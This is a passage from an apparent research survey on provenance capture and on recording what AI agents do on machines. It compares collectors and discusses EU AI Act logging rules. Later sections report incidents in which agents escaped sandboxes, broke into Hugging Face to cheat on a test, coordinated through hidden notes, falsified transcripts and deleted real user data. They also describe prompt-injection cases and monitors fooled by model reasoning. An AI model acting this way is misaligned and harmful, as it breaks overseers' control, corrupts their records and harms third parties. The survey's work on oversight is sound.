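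None of the four tools maintains a long-term provenance graph. They send events or alarms to the organisation's log system, and the organisation decides what to keep. A Falco alarm could include the name of a program and the shell that started it but, like a process tree, would not show which files had passed between programs.

*LODESTONE* (2026), a research system for investigating attacks, builds a graph from such events, using Sysdig's records on Linux and the system's own event records on Windows. An organisation that already ran Sysdig could therefore try provenance analysis without a new collector. But it would also have to record file reads and writes, and in the benchmarks these tools either lost events or used a lot of processor time under that load.

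General distrust of monitoring inside the kernel is a weak explanation for low adoption, because organisations that run these tools have accepted such monitoring when somebody maintains the software and it works on a standard kernel. By 2026, CamFlow met neither condition. eAudit works on a standard kernel, but no company backs it.

### Reduced adoption or rejection

Through these products, organisations arguably adopted provenance in a reduced form. Process trees are the best evidence for this. Hassan and colleagues reported in 2020 that CrowdStrike's product could show the chain of processes leading to an alarm, which is backward tracing without the files. They also cited a survey in which 61% of organisations used EDR mainly to see attackers' methods and support investigations, much like the forensic use that the builders of provenance systems had in mind. DistDet went further and sent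 small provenance graphs from more than 22,000 computers. Microsoft's new feature suggests that at least some customers want more file records than they get by default.

The products also provide evidence that the market rejected complete records. Trend Micro left file opens out of its default settings despite its interest in provenance. The leading products of 2020 deleted events within days, and Microsoft promotes its feature as a way to avoid collecting everything. Because vendors compete, any that expected customers to pay for a complete record had good reason to offer one.

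None of these documents describes a vendor that offered a complete record at a stated price and failed to find buyers, so they do not show that customers rejected one. Vendors chose events to support their rules, and customers may never have considered the events that were missing. RapSheet and SysArmor are not good evidence of reduced adoption either, since one was a prototype and the other ran on one computer. The facts support only the narrower conclusion that vendors found a market for showing which process started which, but apparently did not expect a record of every file read to earn back its cost.

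Vendors probably already have the data to settle the question. Trend Micro could count how many customers turn on hypersensitive mode, how many computers they use it on, and how many customers later turn it off. If most of those who tried it kept it on everywhere, the default settings would understate demand for fuller records. If they turned it off after a few weeks, that would be evidence that they had rejected it. Vendors could also count how often analysts follow a link through a file instead of staying in the process tree, and how many investigations fail because an event was missing or had expired.

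Public comparisons of EDR products don't show how customers use them. The EDR Telemetry Project, for example, whose documentation appears on Ecosyste.ms, compares the kinds of event that products make available.

A vendor could also test demand directly by offering complete recording, with a year of storage, for a customer's few most important servers. Even at the TRACE host's rate, the disks would cost only about $200 per server. If customers refused the offer at a price close to the full cost, including support, it would be hard to argue that they wanted the history and only lacked a product.

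## Experiments with operating-system capture for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets the model act on a computer. The model answers a request with a tool call, such as a command to run. The software runs the command and gives the model the output, and this repeats until the model finishes the task. The software can also keep an application trace, which lists the model calls and tool calls. Since 2025, several research groups have built collectors that record what the commands do to the machine.

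### A job that runs after the agent has exited

Suppose the user in the worked example asks an agent to produce the price report every morning. The agent writes a script that runs the downloader and the report program. It then adds a line to the job list of cron, the Linux scheduler, and exits. At seven the next morning, cron runs the script, which produces a new report.pdf.

The application trace contains two tool calls, one that wrote the script and one that edited the job list. It omits the download and the report because neither cron nor the script sends anything to the agent's software. A complete operating-system record would include both, and a backward trace from report.pdf would lead through the script to the agent. But that trace would stop at the agent's process, which may have handled dozens of requests that day, and would not show which request led to the script.

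System calls also don't record why an agent took an action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The deletion looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent followed an instruction planted in a document it had retrieved.

A single tool call can hide a lot of activity. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran ten agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) on the same 11 coding tasks. Each tool call started an average of 3 programs in CAMEL and 117 in MetaGPT. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more everyday case, in which an agent runs a script it wrote earlier and the script saves changes to a shared code project. Software that checks only tool calls would miss the save.

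### AgentSight matches messages to events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a collector that records the messages between an agent and its model, along with the agent's effects on the machine. The messages are encrypted in transit, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt them and copies the plain text. Other eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks the agent's descendant processes and discards events from unrelated processes.

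AgentSight then uses three clues to decide which message led to which event. It checks whether the process that produced the event descends from the agent and whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model. It also searches the event's details for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

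Zheng and colleagues described three trials. In the first, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the second trial, an agent kept repeating a failed web search. An application trace would probably have shown this too, because the problem was repeated tool calls. In the third, six agents working on the same code delayed one another by locking files, which is harder to see from tool calls alone.

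AgentSight would miss the morning report that the agent scheduled with cron. Its filter keeps only processes descended from the agent, and cron is not one of them, so it would discard the job's activity at seven. Even without the filter, timing would not link the job to the model's reply, because the job starts hours later.

### Marks that travel with files

*Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem. It ignores the conversation with the model and instead marks the agent's process, then passes the mark on by four rules:

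- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process marks any ordinary file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process exits, Agent-Warden links it to its parent, whether or not the parent used its output.

In the example, the agent marks the script and the job list by writing them. Cron reads the list, becomes marked and passes the mark to the script, the downloader, the report program and finally report.pdf.

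However, cron also runs other people's jobs. If Agent-Warden followed its rules literally, every job cron started from then on would inherit the mark, including an unrelated nightly backup, and so would every file those jobs wrote. This is another dependency explosion caused by a long-running process. Cui and colleagues knowingly accept some false links, particularly from the fourth rule, to miss fewer real ones.

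The researchers tested a similar case without cron. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read the file and wrote to a log. Langfuse, which records application traces, had no record of the monitoring script. Agent-Warden linked the log to the agent because it attaches the mark to the file itself, not to its name. It succeeded in all 30 runs for each of two versions of the software on two types of processor. The tool is therefore reliable in this scenario, but the researchers designed the scenario to produce a known graph, so the result is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere.

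Agent-Warden does not follow data through pipes, network connections or memory-mapped files. It also keeps the marks in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel discards its information about a file to free space. If the machine restarted during the night, Agent-Warden could no longer link the morning report to the agent.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. It reads the conversation with the model, as AgentSight does, and gives each new, independent prompt its own number. This number is a label that passes from a process to its children, to the files that process writes, and to any program that later opens or runs those files. It also passes through network sockets. A backward trace from report.pdf could therefore end at a particular request, not just at the agent.

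An agent's messages to the model already show where one request ends and the next begins, so nobody has to modify the agent to split its work into units, as Lee and colleagues had to do for each long-running program. The split is imperfect because something left over from an earlier request can influence a later one. AgentLoupe records such connections between labels separately.

Bao and colleagues tested the cron case with a malicious script. AgentLoupe's 165 log entries connected the original request to the script, the scheduled run and the network connection that the script opened. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

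It also has rules to stop labels from spreading too far. For example, an older label cannot replace a newer one, and users can set labels to expire. These rules might contain the problem with cron's other jobs, but the paper does not report a test of this.

### Running cost, and the time spent waiting

Bao and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. The table shows the average time over five runs without recording and the percentage by which each collector increased it.

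| Task | No recording | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 167.14 s | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Write a program | 100.40 s | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compile source code | 23.00 s | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The compilation is the most informative test because it depends least on the model. AgentLoupe added no measurable time there until it began passing labels, so the labels account for almost all of the overhead on that task. Times for the other two tasks vary with the speed and number of the model's replies, so a difference of two or three percentage points over five runs could easily be chance. AgentSight reported overheads of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three similar tasks, with three runs of each.

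Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead in a test that started programs and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times without waiting for a model. The 3.5% was measured on an ARM processor. On a faster AMD processor, Agent-Warden's two versions added 0.2% and 1.1%, both smaller than the normal variation between runs. The test was more demanding than an ordinary agent task, but Agent-Warden also records fewer kinds of event than AgentLoupe.

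None of the three papers measured how much log data was lost. This is a serious omission because the CamFlow benchmarks showed that a collector can look fast while dropping most events.

Capture overhead may be less noticeable with agents than with ordinary programs, because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. In Hong's tests, waiting took between 47% and 78% of the running time, depending on the framework. If a collector slows local work by 10% and the agent waits 60% of the time, the whole task takes only 4% longer. ActPlane, which enforces rules on agents by passing labels in the kernel, shows the same pattern, with an overhead of 1.9% on agent tasks and up to 8.4% on compiling the Linux kernel.

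Agents do not always wait that long for the model. In the 144 coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured, the model took only 40% to 45% of the time, starting the agent and its container took 31% to 48%, and running tools took the rest. If the model took 42% of the time, slowing everything else by 10% would make the whole task nearly 6% longer.

Even when an agent's waiting time hides the delay a collector adds, the collector still uses processor time. This matters on a server that runs many agents, because one agent can use the processor while another waits. The *AgentCgroup* measurements suggest that such a server would have processor time to spare, since 32 to 64 agents would fill 128 GB of memory while using less than 36% of the processor capacity. Lost events may be a harder problem, because agents do their local work in short bursts and collectors lose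 events when many arrive at once.

The low figures also depend on eBPF. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested a collector that can run on Windows, macOS and Linux because it checks at intervals which processes exist. It made three Linux workloads, all heavy in file operations and short-lived processes, take 62% to 409% longer. It also missed many processes. Checking every 20 milliseconds caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs, and checking every half second never caught it.

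### Less to store, if the marks stay narrow

A collector that follows one agent has much less to store than one that records a whole machine. AgentLoupe's two attack tests produced 165 and 126 log entries, compared with millions of events a day on DARPA's TRACE host. The tests covered a handful of model interactions rather than a day's work, so this comparison exaggerates the reduction. Some reduction is probably real, though, because most activity on most machines has nothing to do with an agent.

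The further the marks spread, the less marking reduces the size of the record. *Argus* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a system for blocking attacks on agents, shows how quickly marks can spread. A command that reads a password file passes its mark to the agent along with its output, and the agent then passes the mark to every later command in the session. The mark then no longer separates commands that used the password from commands that did not. Nobody has yet run one of these collectors for months on a busy machine and reported how many files ended up marked.

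### Upkeep moves to the agent's software

The three new collectors run on standard kernels, so they avoid the patching that made PASS and LPM so hard to maintain.

AgentSight's developers argued that their design would be easy to maintain because system calls and network protocols change much more slowly than agent frameworks. This is a good argument for the part that records system calls, but reading the agent's conversation with the model is more fragile. Claude Code and many other agents contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each program. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by keywords in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, and a change of format could break it. Maintainers of both tools therefore have to keep up with products that companies update far more often than Linux. Agent-Warden avoids this work but does not capture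 what anyone asked the agent to do.

According to the documentation of eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, a later release of AgentSight, eBPF recording needs Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, the program instead reads the session files that agents write for themselves, a form of application trace. It cannot use eBPF to follow Cursor, a popular AI code editor, because Cursor's encryption functions are embedded deep inside the program and its messages use a different format. The AI code editors on many programmers' own computers are thus the hardest to cover, as Windows was for earlier provenance systems.

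Alibaba Cloud provides a better sign for adoption. According to its *Using AgentSight* (2026), an eBPF tool called AgentSight starts by default in an edition of the company's Linux made for agents. Some of the researchers behind the academic AgentSight project also worked with Alibaba staff on ActPlane, but this does not establish that the company's tool comes from theirs. A large company now maintains operating-system capture for agents and ships it enabled, which no company did for PASS or CamFlow.

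The company advertises something much narrower than a provenance graph. The first feature on its list is a count of tokens, the units of text that determine what a customer pays for a model, and Alibaba Cloud's release notes describe the tool's purpose as token observability. The tool also records model calls and the commands that start processes, but the feature list does not mention which files those processes read. In the price report example, such a record would resemble the process tree that EDR products already offer.

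### Letting a model read the record

Analysts who tried provenance graphs often found them too complicated, but a language model might be able to read the graphs for them. A user could ask where a figure in the morning report came from and get the answer in a sentence. The trials with AgentSight and AgentLoupe suggest that a model can do this for a short record. *Minos* (2026) used four cooperating AI agents to trace attacks backward through large provenance graphs. In 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets, the agents reconstructed the attacks more faithfully than earlier methods and produced smaller graphs.

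There is less evidence for using a model to read agents' records. In AgentLoupe's two tests, the model rated both attacks at threat level 5, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90, but those numbers are the model's own estimates. The AgentSight and AgentLoupe papers do not report how often the model raised an alarm about harmless work, and false alarms made earlier detectors very hard to use. The record may also contain text written by an attacker, which could mislead the model reading it as it misled the agent's model.

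Nobody has shown that people work better with these tools. Wong and Chen say they did not measure whether their graphs help people find faults.

### Wrong links and missing links

A collector that joins application traces with process records can match them wrongly. ExecWeave links a command in the application trace to a process only if exactly one matching process appears within a time limit, three seconds by default. Wong and Chen found that this rule links the command to the wrong process when the right one is missing from the record and one similar process remains.

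If two agents each start a Python script at about the same moment and the collector misses the first agent's script, the only match for that agent's command is the second agent's script. The graph then attributes the second script's actions to the first agent. Wong and Chen argue that such a mistake can be worse than an admitted gap, because people treat a line in a graph as proof. AgentSight's ancestry check would separate the two agents if each had its own process, but it would not separate two sub-agents (helpers to which an agent delegates work) that shared one.

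AgentLoupe's labels replace this guesswork with fixed rules, but the rules can also create false links, as in the cron example, or miss real ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often either error occurs and that they evaluated AgentLoupe only through case studies.

AgentSight has three case studies, AgentLoupe two and Agent-Warden one, and the people who built each tool chose its tests. DARPA's exercises, which used independent attackers, were more demanding. A comparable test for agents would need many ordinary and faulty runs, with an independent record of which request caused which effect.

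### Effects the machine cannot see

Many agents do much of their work through online services. When an agent uses one to send an email or change a customer's record, operating-system capture records an encrypted connection and little else. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read the agent's messages at the point of encryption, but they cannot record what the service then does. Wong and Chen note that a collector on the user's machine cannot observe a remote tool's processes unless the tool's provider supplies a record. The application trace at least contains the tool call and the reply.

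Some agents never run on the user's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on office computers, excludes agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. It also excludes agents in virtual machines and containers, whose processes it describes as invisible from the host. An organisation could put a collector inside its own virtual machines, but not inside those run by a cloud provider.

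For agents that do run locally, reading the agents' own logs may be enough. *ADR* (2026) describes a program that does this hourly, taking 0.182 seconds each time. It recovers the prompts, the tool calls and the agent's stated reasoning, none of which an ordinary EDR product records. It would miss the report that cron produced the next morning, and it relies on logs that a compromised agent could alter. But it needs no kernel access, and many organisations may decide that the missing events do not justify running a second collector.

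### Following an agent is not recording a machine

AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe all start from a known agent and follow its effects. Their users know in advance that they will want to find out what the agent did, so the systems can leave out almost everything else. Other projects have an even narrower scope. *Agent libOS* (2026) records how model calls, tools and human decisions led to one another inside the software that runs the agent, and expressly does not try to cover the whole host.

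If these tools succeed, they will show that kernel labels are useful and that organisations will accept eBPF collectors for this purpose, but not that recording everything on a machine is worthwhile. Suppose the morning report is wrong because the agent's script used a product list that a colleague's program had damaged a week earlier. That program had no connection with the agent, so none of the three collectors would have recorded its write, and a backward trace would end at the damaged list. Only a collector that was recording the whole machine at the time could identify the program responsible.

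## What operators of AI agents record and must keep

AI agents could create the steady demand that whole-system provenance capture has lacked, because an organisation that lets software act on its own will sometimes need to find out what the software did. Operators keep records for this purpose, but so far these mostly cover the agent's exchanges with its model and the tools it used, not what happened on the machine.

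### Application traces

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a common format for such records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises what software reports about how it runs. Its basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation and usually links to the larger operation it belongs to. The conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. One published version marks them as still in development.

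If the user asked for a daily price report, the trace would contain a span for the request and, inside it, a span for each call to the model and each of the two tool calls. Axiom, which sells software for storing and searching such traces, asks developers to add the agent's name and the conversation's identifier when these are available. The trace can therefore show which request led to a tool call.

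None of these span types represents a file or an operating-system process. A tool span may include the text of a command, but the programs that the command starts and the files they read appear only if those programs report them. Langfuse had this gap in the test of Agent-Warden, and the session files that coding agents keep on a user's computer have it too.

On employees' computers, EDR sensors partly fill the gap. They record process starts regardless of what caused them, so a command that a coding agent runs appears beneath the agent in the process tree. But the morning report would appear beneath cron, with no link to the agent. An organisation that has EDR and keeps its application traces can still answer many questions by comparing the two, without installing another collector.

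Researchers who study agents also use the word provenance, but usually not for records of operating-system events. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works and described a graph that connects prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and claims. They distinguish influence from support, because a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. An operating-system record could at best show the influence. The fifteen works they started their search from include no system that records operating-system events. They also found that few works reported protecting traces against tampering, a problem that the builders of LPM and eAudit had worked on.

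Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the deleted file, list six questions for anyone auditing an agent: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, why it led to a dangerous action, and what damage resulted. They rated both general provenance graphs and application tracing as answering each question only partly, and rated the rival format they were introducing as answering all six fully. Despite their interest in the outcome, the equal ratings for the two existing methods are plausible, because application traces omit effects on the machine and provenance graphs leave out the reasons for actions.

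### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

A legal duty to keep records could create demand for provenance capture among operators who would not otherwise want it. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its life |
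| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months |

Article 12 defines the logs by their purpose. They must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after release, and oversee its use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. None of the three articles mentions files, processes or system calls.

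The duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

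A cautious operator could read Article 12 broadly. Suppose an agent that screens job applicants writes a script to rank them and schedules it to run every night. The application trace contains only the tool calls that created the script, so the operator might need another record to notice if it starts to rank people wrongly. But the script could keep its own log of applicants and scores, and a regulator would learn more from that log than from a list of the files the script had opened.

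Six months is also much longer than the few days of events that leading EDR products kept in 2020. At the data rate of DARPA's TRACE host, a complete six-month record would take about 1 TB per machine. Some of it would be personal data, and European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data their purpose needs. Together, the two laws favour a narrow log kept for a long time.

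### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI investigated the attack as the agents' operator and Hugging Face investigated it as the target, so together their investigations give an unusually full picture of which records mattered.

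Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through the company's security data helped reveal the intrusion. The company later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators recovered the actions from the agents' own logs, which were on an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face obtained these logs while fighting off the attack, then matched them with its own server records.

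A provenance graph of those servers would not have required the agents' logs. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server program to return secret access keys. The agent ran no operating-system command at this stage, so a process tree might have shown nothing unusual. A collector that recorded file reads would have shown the program opening the system file that exposed the keys.

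The provenance graph would not have shown who received the keys. The program handled datasets for many users, so the graph would have linked the keys to every reply it sent afterwards. Investigators would still have needed the log of requests. Another specially made dataset caused the program to return part of its own memory. A collector would have recorded the program reading the dataset and sending a reply, as it did for every user, but not that the reply contained leaked memory.

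For Hugging Face, this was the same use that Hi-Fi had described in its example of Alice, the hypothetical administrator of a compromised web server. A provenance graph would have been about as useful if the intruder had been a person rather than an AI agent. Agents may strengthen this old argument for provenance by making intrusions faster and more common.

OpenAI had to work out what its own agents had done, which is a newer problem. A security alert on 19 July led its investigators to an outside account where the agents had stored files. The files included access keys for Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. This match helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

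Provenance graphs at both companies would probably not have shown that connection. The agents had sent requests through outside services, including one for testing web requests and one for taking screenshots of web pages. A trace from either company would have stopped at these services because neither company had a collector there.

A provenance graph would also have been a poor record of how the agents cooperated. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test machines. Every agent contacted the same long-running server, so a graph would have linked each agent to all those that had written anything earlier, which is far less informative than the notes themselves.

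Two questions suited forward tracing better. In one case, agents replaced a trusted container image (a packaged program with its files) in Artifactory's storage with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had fetched or run the replacement. A complete graph of Artifactory and the test machines could have settled whether any had. A reliable log of downloads from Artifactory might have too, with much less overhead.

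In the other case, agents using a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A forward trace from the earlier attack could have listed the files the earlier agents had written, including the keys, which would have been a real advantage over searching transcripts from many separate runs. But OpenAI detected the renewed attack only on 19 July, the day the second group found the keys, so nobody had a reason to run the trace in time.

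More complete records would not have sped up the response. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

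In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Investigators then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The investigators found no other case as serious.

A record of network connections would show more directly than a search through transcripts which tests reached the internet. Either an operating-system collector or a firewall could have supplied one, but it would have had to cover the systems of Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic wrote that the two companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests they already had some of the records they needed.

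In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its test, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. The transcript contains the request to delete the account, but the company's database is the best evidence of what was deleted. A collector on the test machine would have recorded little more than a network connection. On the company's server, it would have recorded the database program writing to its files, but not which account the program removed. For the same reason, LPM had to collect database queries separately. A database log and a backup would have been more useful to the company than a provenance graph.

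In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. A forward trace on each system could have listed every file the package read and every connection it made, whereas Claude's transcript could contain only what the package sent back. A complete graph would have been useful here, but the owners of the 15 systems would have needed to be recording one already. Anthropic could not have known in advance which machines would be affected.

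A provenance graph would not have helped with the most difficult question, which was why the models kept going. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning when it wrote that Claude had taken the real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from that reasoning. Its investigators had shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.

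### Whether an agent's own account is enough

These incidents are strong evidence that operators should not rely on an agent's account of itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the OpenAI incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A collector in the kernel records what a program does independently of the transcript, so it could expose such false entries.

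The collector itself would need protection. OpenAI's agents gained full control of some of the machines they ran on, and an intruder with that much control can usually switch off recording, as the attackers in DARPA's exercise did with SPADE. An independent record therefore has to be sent off the machine quickly or collected from outside the sandbox.

However, a record can be independent of an agent's reasoning without containing operating-system events. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would have flagged Mythos 5's actions. With the full transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of them, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning from the application trace they already had, leaving the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor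 flagged about 50%.

The same approach failed for an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system. The monitor flagged the model's reasoning but not its actions. Anthropic suggested that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the actions did any harm. More information about their effects would help, but those effects were on the other company's system.

### Cheaper ways to control an agent

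Sandboxes, permissions and version control reduce the need for a record by preventing damage or making it reversible. If the agent that makes the price report can write to only one folder and contact only one web server, there is much less to trace. Version control, which stores earlier versions of files, lets the user undo a bad change without knowing exactly how it happened. Neither version control nor a provenance graph can recall an email or restore an account in another company's database.

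Permissions can also make ordinary logs more useful. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one Artifactory login, so it was harder to tell from the server's log which run had sent a request. A provenance graph that covered all the test machines could trace each request to a process. Giving each run its own login would do much the same, and would also have let OpenAI revoke one run's access without affecting the rest.

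Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its first response was mostly containment, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and built software that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs. It also asked outside testers to monitor models' reasoning, actions and network activity.

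OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, which shows the risk of relying on containment alone. OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and Anthropic's test shows that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor.

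Both companies are also recording more on the machines. OpenAI is adding sensors to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring to reveal unexpected behaviour as it happens. It did most of its security work before the July incidents. These descriptions are much closer to EDR than to a complete history of every file and process.

These choices are the best available evidence about demand. Both companies had just had serious incidents, and both have the money and skills to run almost any collector. They wanted more records, but they chose narrower ones than a whole-system graph and relied more on containment. However, the evidence is only a few months old, and both companies were responding to an emergency, when preventing another escape matters more than reconstructing what happened.

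Their needs may also differ from those of an ordinary office. The incidents happened in tests that ran without the usual safeguards and asked models to attack computers, and most of the damage was to other companies' systems. An office is more likely to face something like the damaged product list, where an agent and several other programs change shared files for months before anyone notices a mistake. A complete graph would be most useful there, but such mistakes are rarely investigated publicly, so there is little evidence of how often they happen or what they cost.
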